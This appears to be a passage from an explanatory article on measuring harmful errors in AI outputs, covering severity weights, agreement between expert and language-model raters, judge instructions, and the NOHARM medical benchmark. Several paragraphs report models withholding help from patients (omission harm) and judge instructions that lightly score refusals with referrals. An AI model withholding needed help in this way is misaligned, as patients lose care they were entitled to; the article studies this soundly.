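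Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If one model makes at most as many severe errors as another, at most as many errors that are at least moderate, and at most as many errors in total, its weighted total is no higher for any weights that increase with severity. In the example, A has fewer severe errors than B but more errors that are at least moderate (110 versus 98), so which model has the lower weighted total depends on the weights. Publishing the counts at each severity level lets readers check this and apply their own weights.

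Counting severe errors can also give the opposite ranking from counting the cases that contain them. In the first version of NOHARM, the two worst models made about 40 severe errors each, while the program that recommended nothing made 29. But the models' errors were concentrated in at most 22% of cases, so recommending nothing put more patients at risk.

### Do raters agree on what is severe?

Weights are useful only if raters can assign errors to the right level. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, studied this with 600 translations from English into Russian. Professional linguists marked the errors and rated their severity from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as major. For every 100 major errors that one expert marked, the table shows what happened when another expert or a language model judged the same translations.

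| Second judge | Didn't mark the error | Rated it 1 or 2 | Rated it 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 35 | 11 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 13 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 15 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 11 | 57 |

Popov and colleagues conclude that both experts and language models substantially under-rate major errors, even when they find them. However, the experts were compared with each other. If we select the errors that one person rated highest, a second person's ratings will usually look low, even if neither is too lenient in general. The experts marked similar numbers of major errors, between 1.0 and 1.1 per translation. GPT-5.4 marked more, about 1.55, and still gave low ratings to 13% of the experts' major errors. In both cases, the raters disagreed about which errors are major. Claude Opus 4.6 marked only 0.77 per translation, so general leniency may explain some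 of its low ratings.

Averaging several ratings reduces this kind of disagreement. In a sample of 519 answers from Wang's study, the reliability of the severity grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for one human expert and 0.85 for the average of three. For language-model judges, it was 0.37 for one and 0.55 for the average of two. By the standard formula for averages, about ten language-model judges would be as reliable as the three experts if the models' mistakes were independent.

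Averaging scores doesn't remove an error that all the raters share. Gringras had two language models judge omissions. Of 551 answers in which Claude Opus 4.6 found some harm from omission, Gemini 3 Flash gave 477 a score of zero. Two physicians who followed Gemini's instructions agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, so the instructions were probably part of the cause. The instructions capped the score at 1 out of 4 for an answer that refused to help but referred the patient to someone who could. More raters following those instructions would have missed the same harms.

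The choice of judge affected which model seemed to withhold the most from patients compared with doctors. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, the gap in omission scores was 0.65 for its own answers and 0.38 for Llama 4's. When Gemini was the judge, rating a larger set of answers, the gaps were 0.06 and 0.83.

Language models are still attractive as judges because they cost less than experts. Popov and colleagues estimate that rating 10,000 translations costs about $48,900 with one professional linguist per translation and $1,720 with a combination of three language models. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing NOHARM's physicians with a jury of language models that rates harm on seven dimensions. Such a jury could rate far more answers, but physicians would still need to check a sample of its scores and question its instructions.

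Experts can also improve a language model's ratings by agreeing on a few examples for it to follow. When Popov and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two examples whose ratings several linguists had agreed on through discussion, the share of major errors it found rose from 53% to 63%. Examples rated by a single expert brought no such improvement.

NOHARM's scale also relies on agreement among experts. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm from omitting the action. The physicians therefore agreed more closely on whether to take an action than on how severe the harm from a mistake would be.

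Patients also didn't set the weights, and they may see the trade-off differently from physicians or researchers. A panel of patients could settle the comparison between models A and B without agreeing on exact weights. They would only have to decide whether one severe error is worse than four moderate ones.
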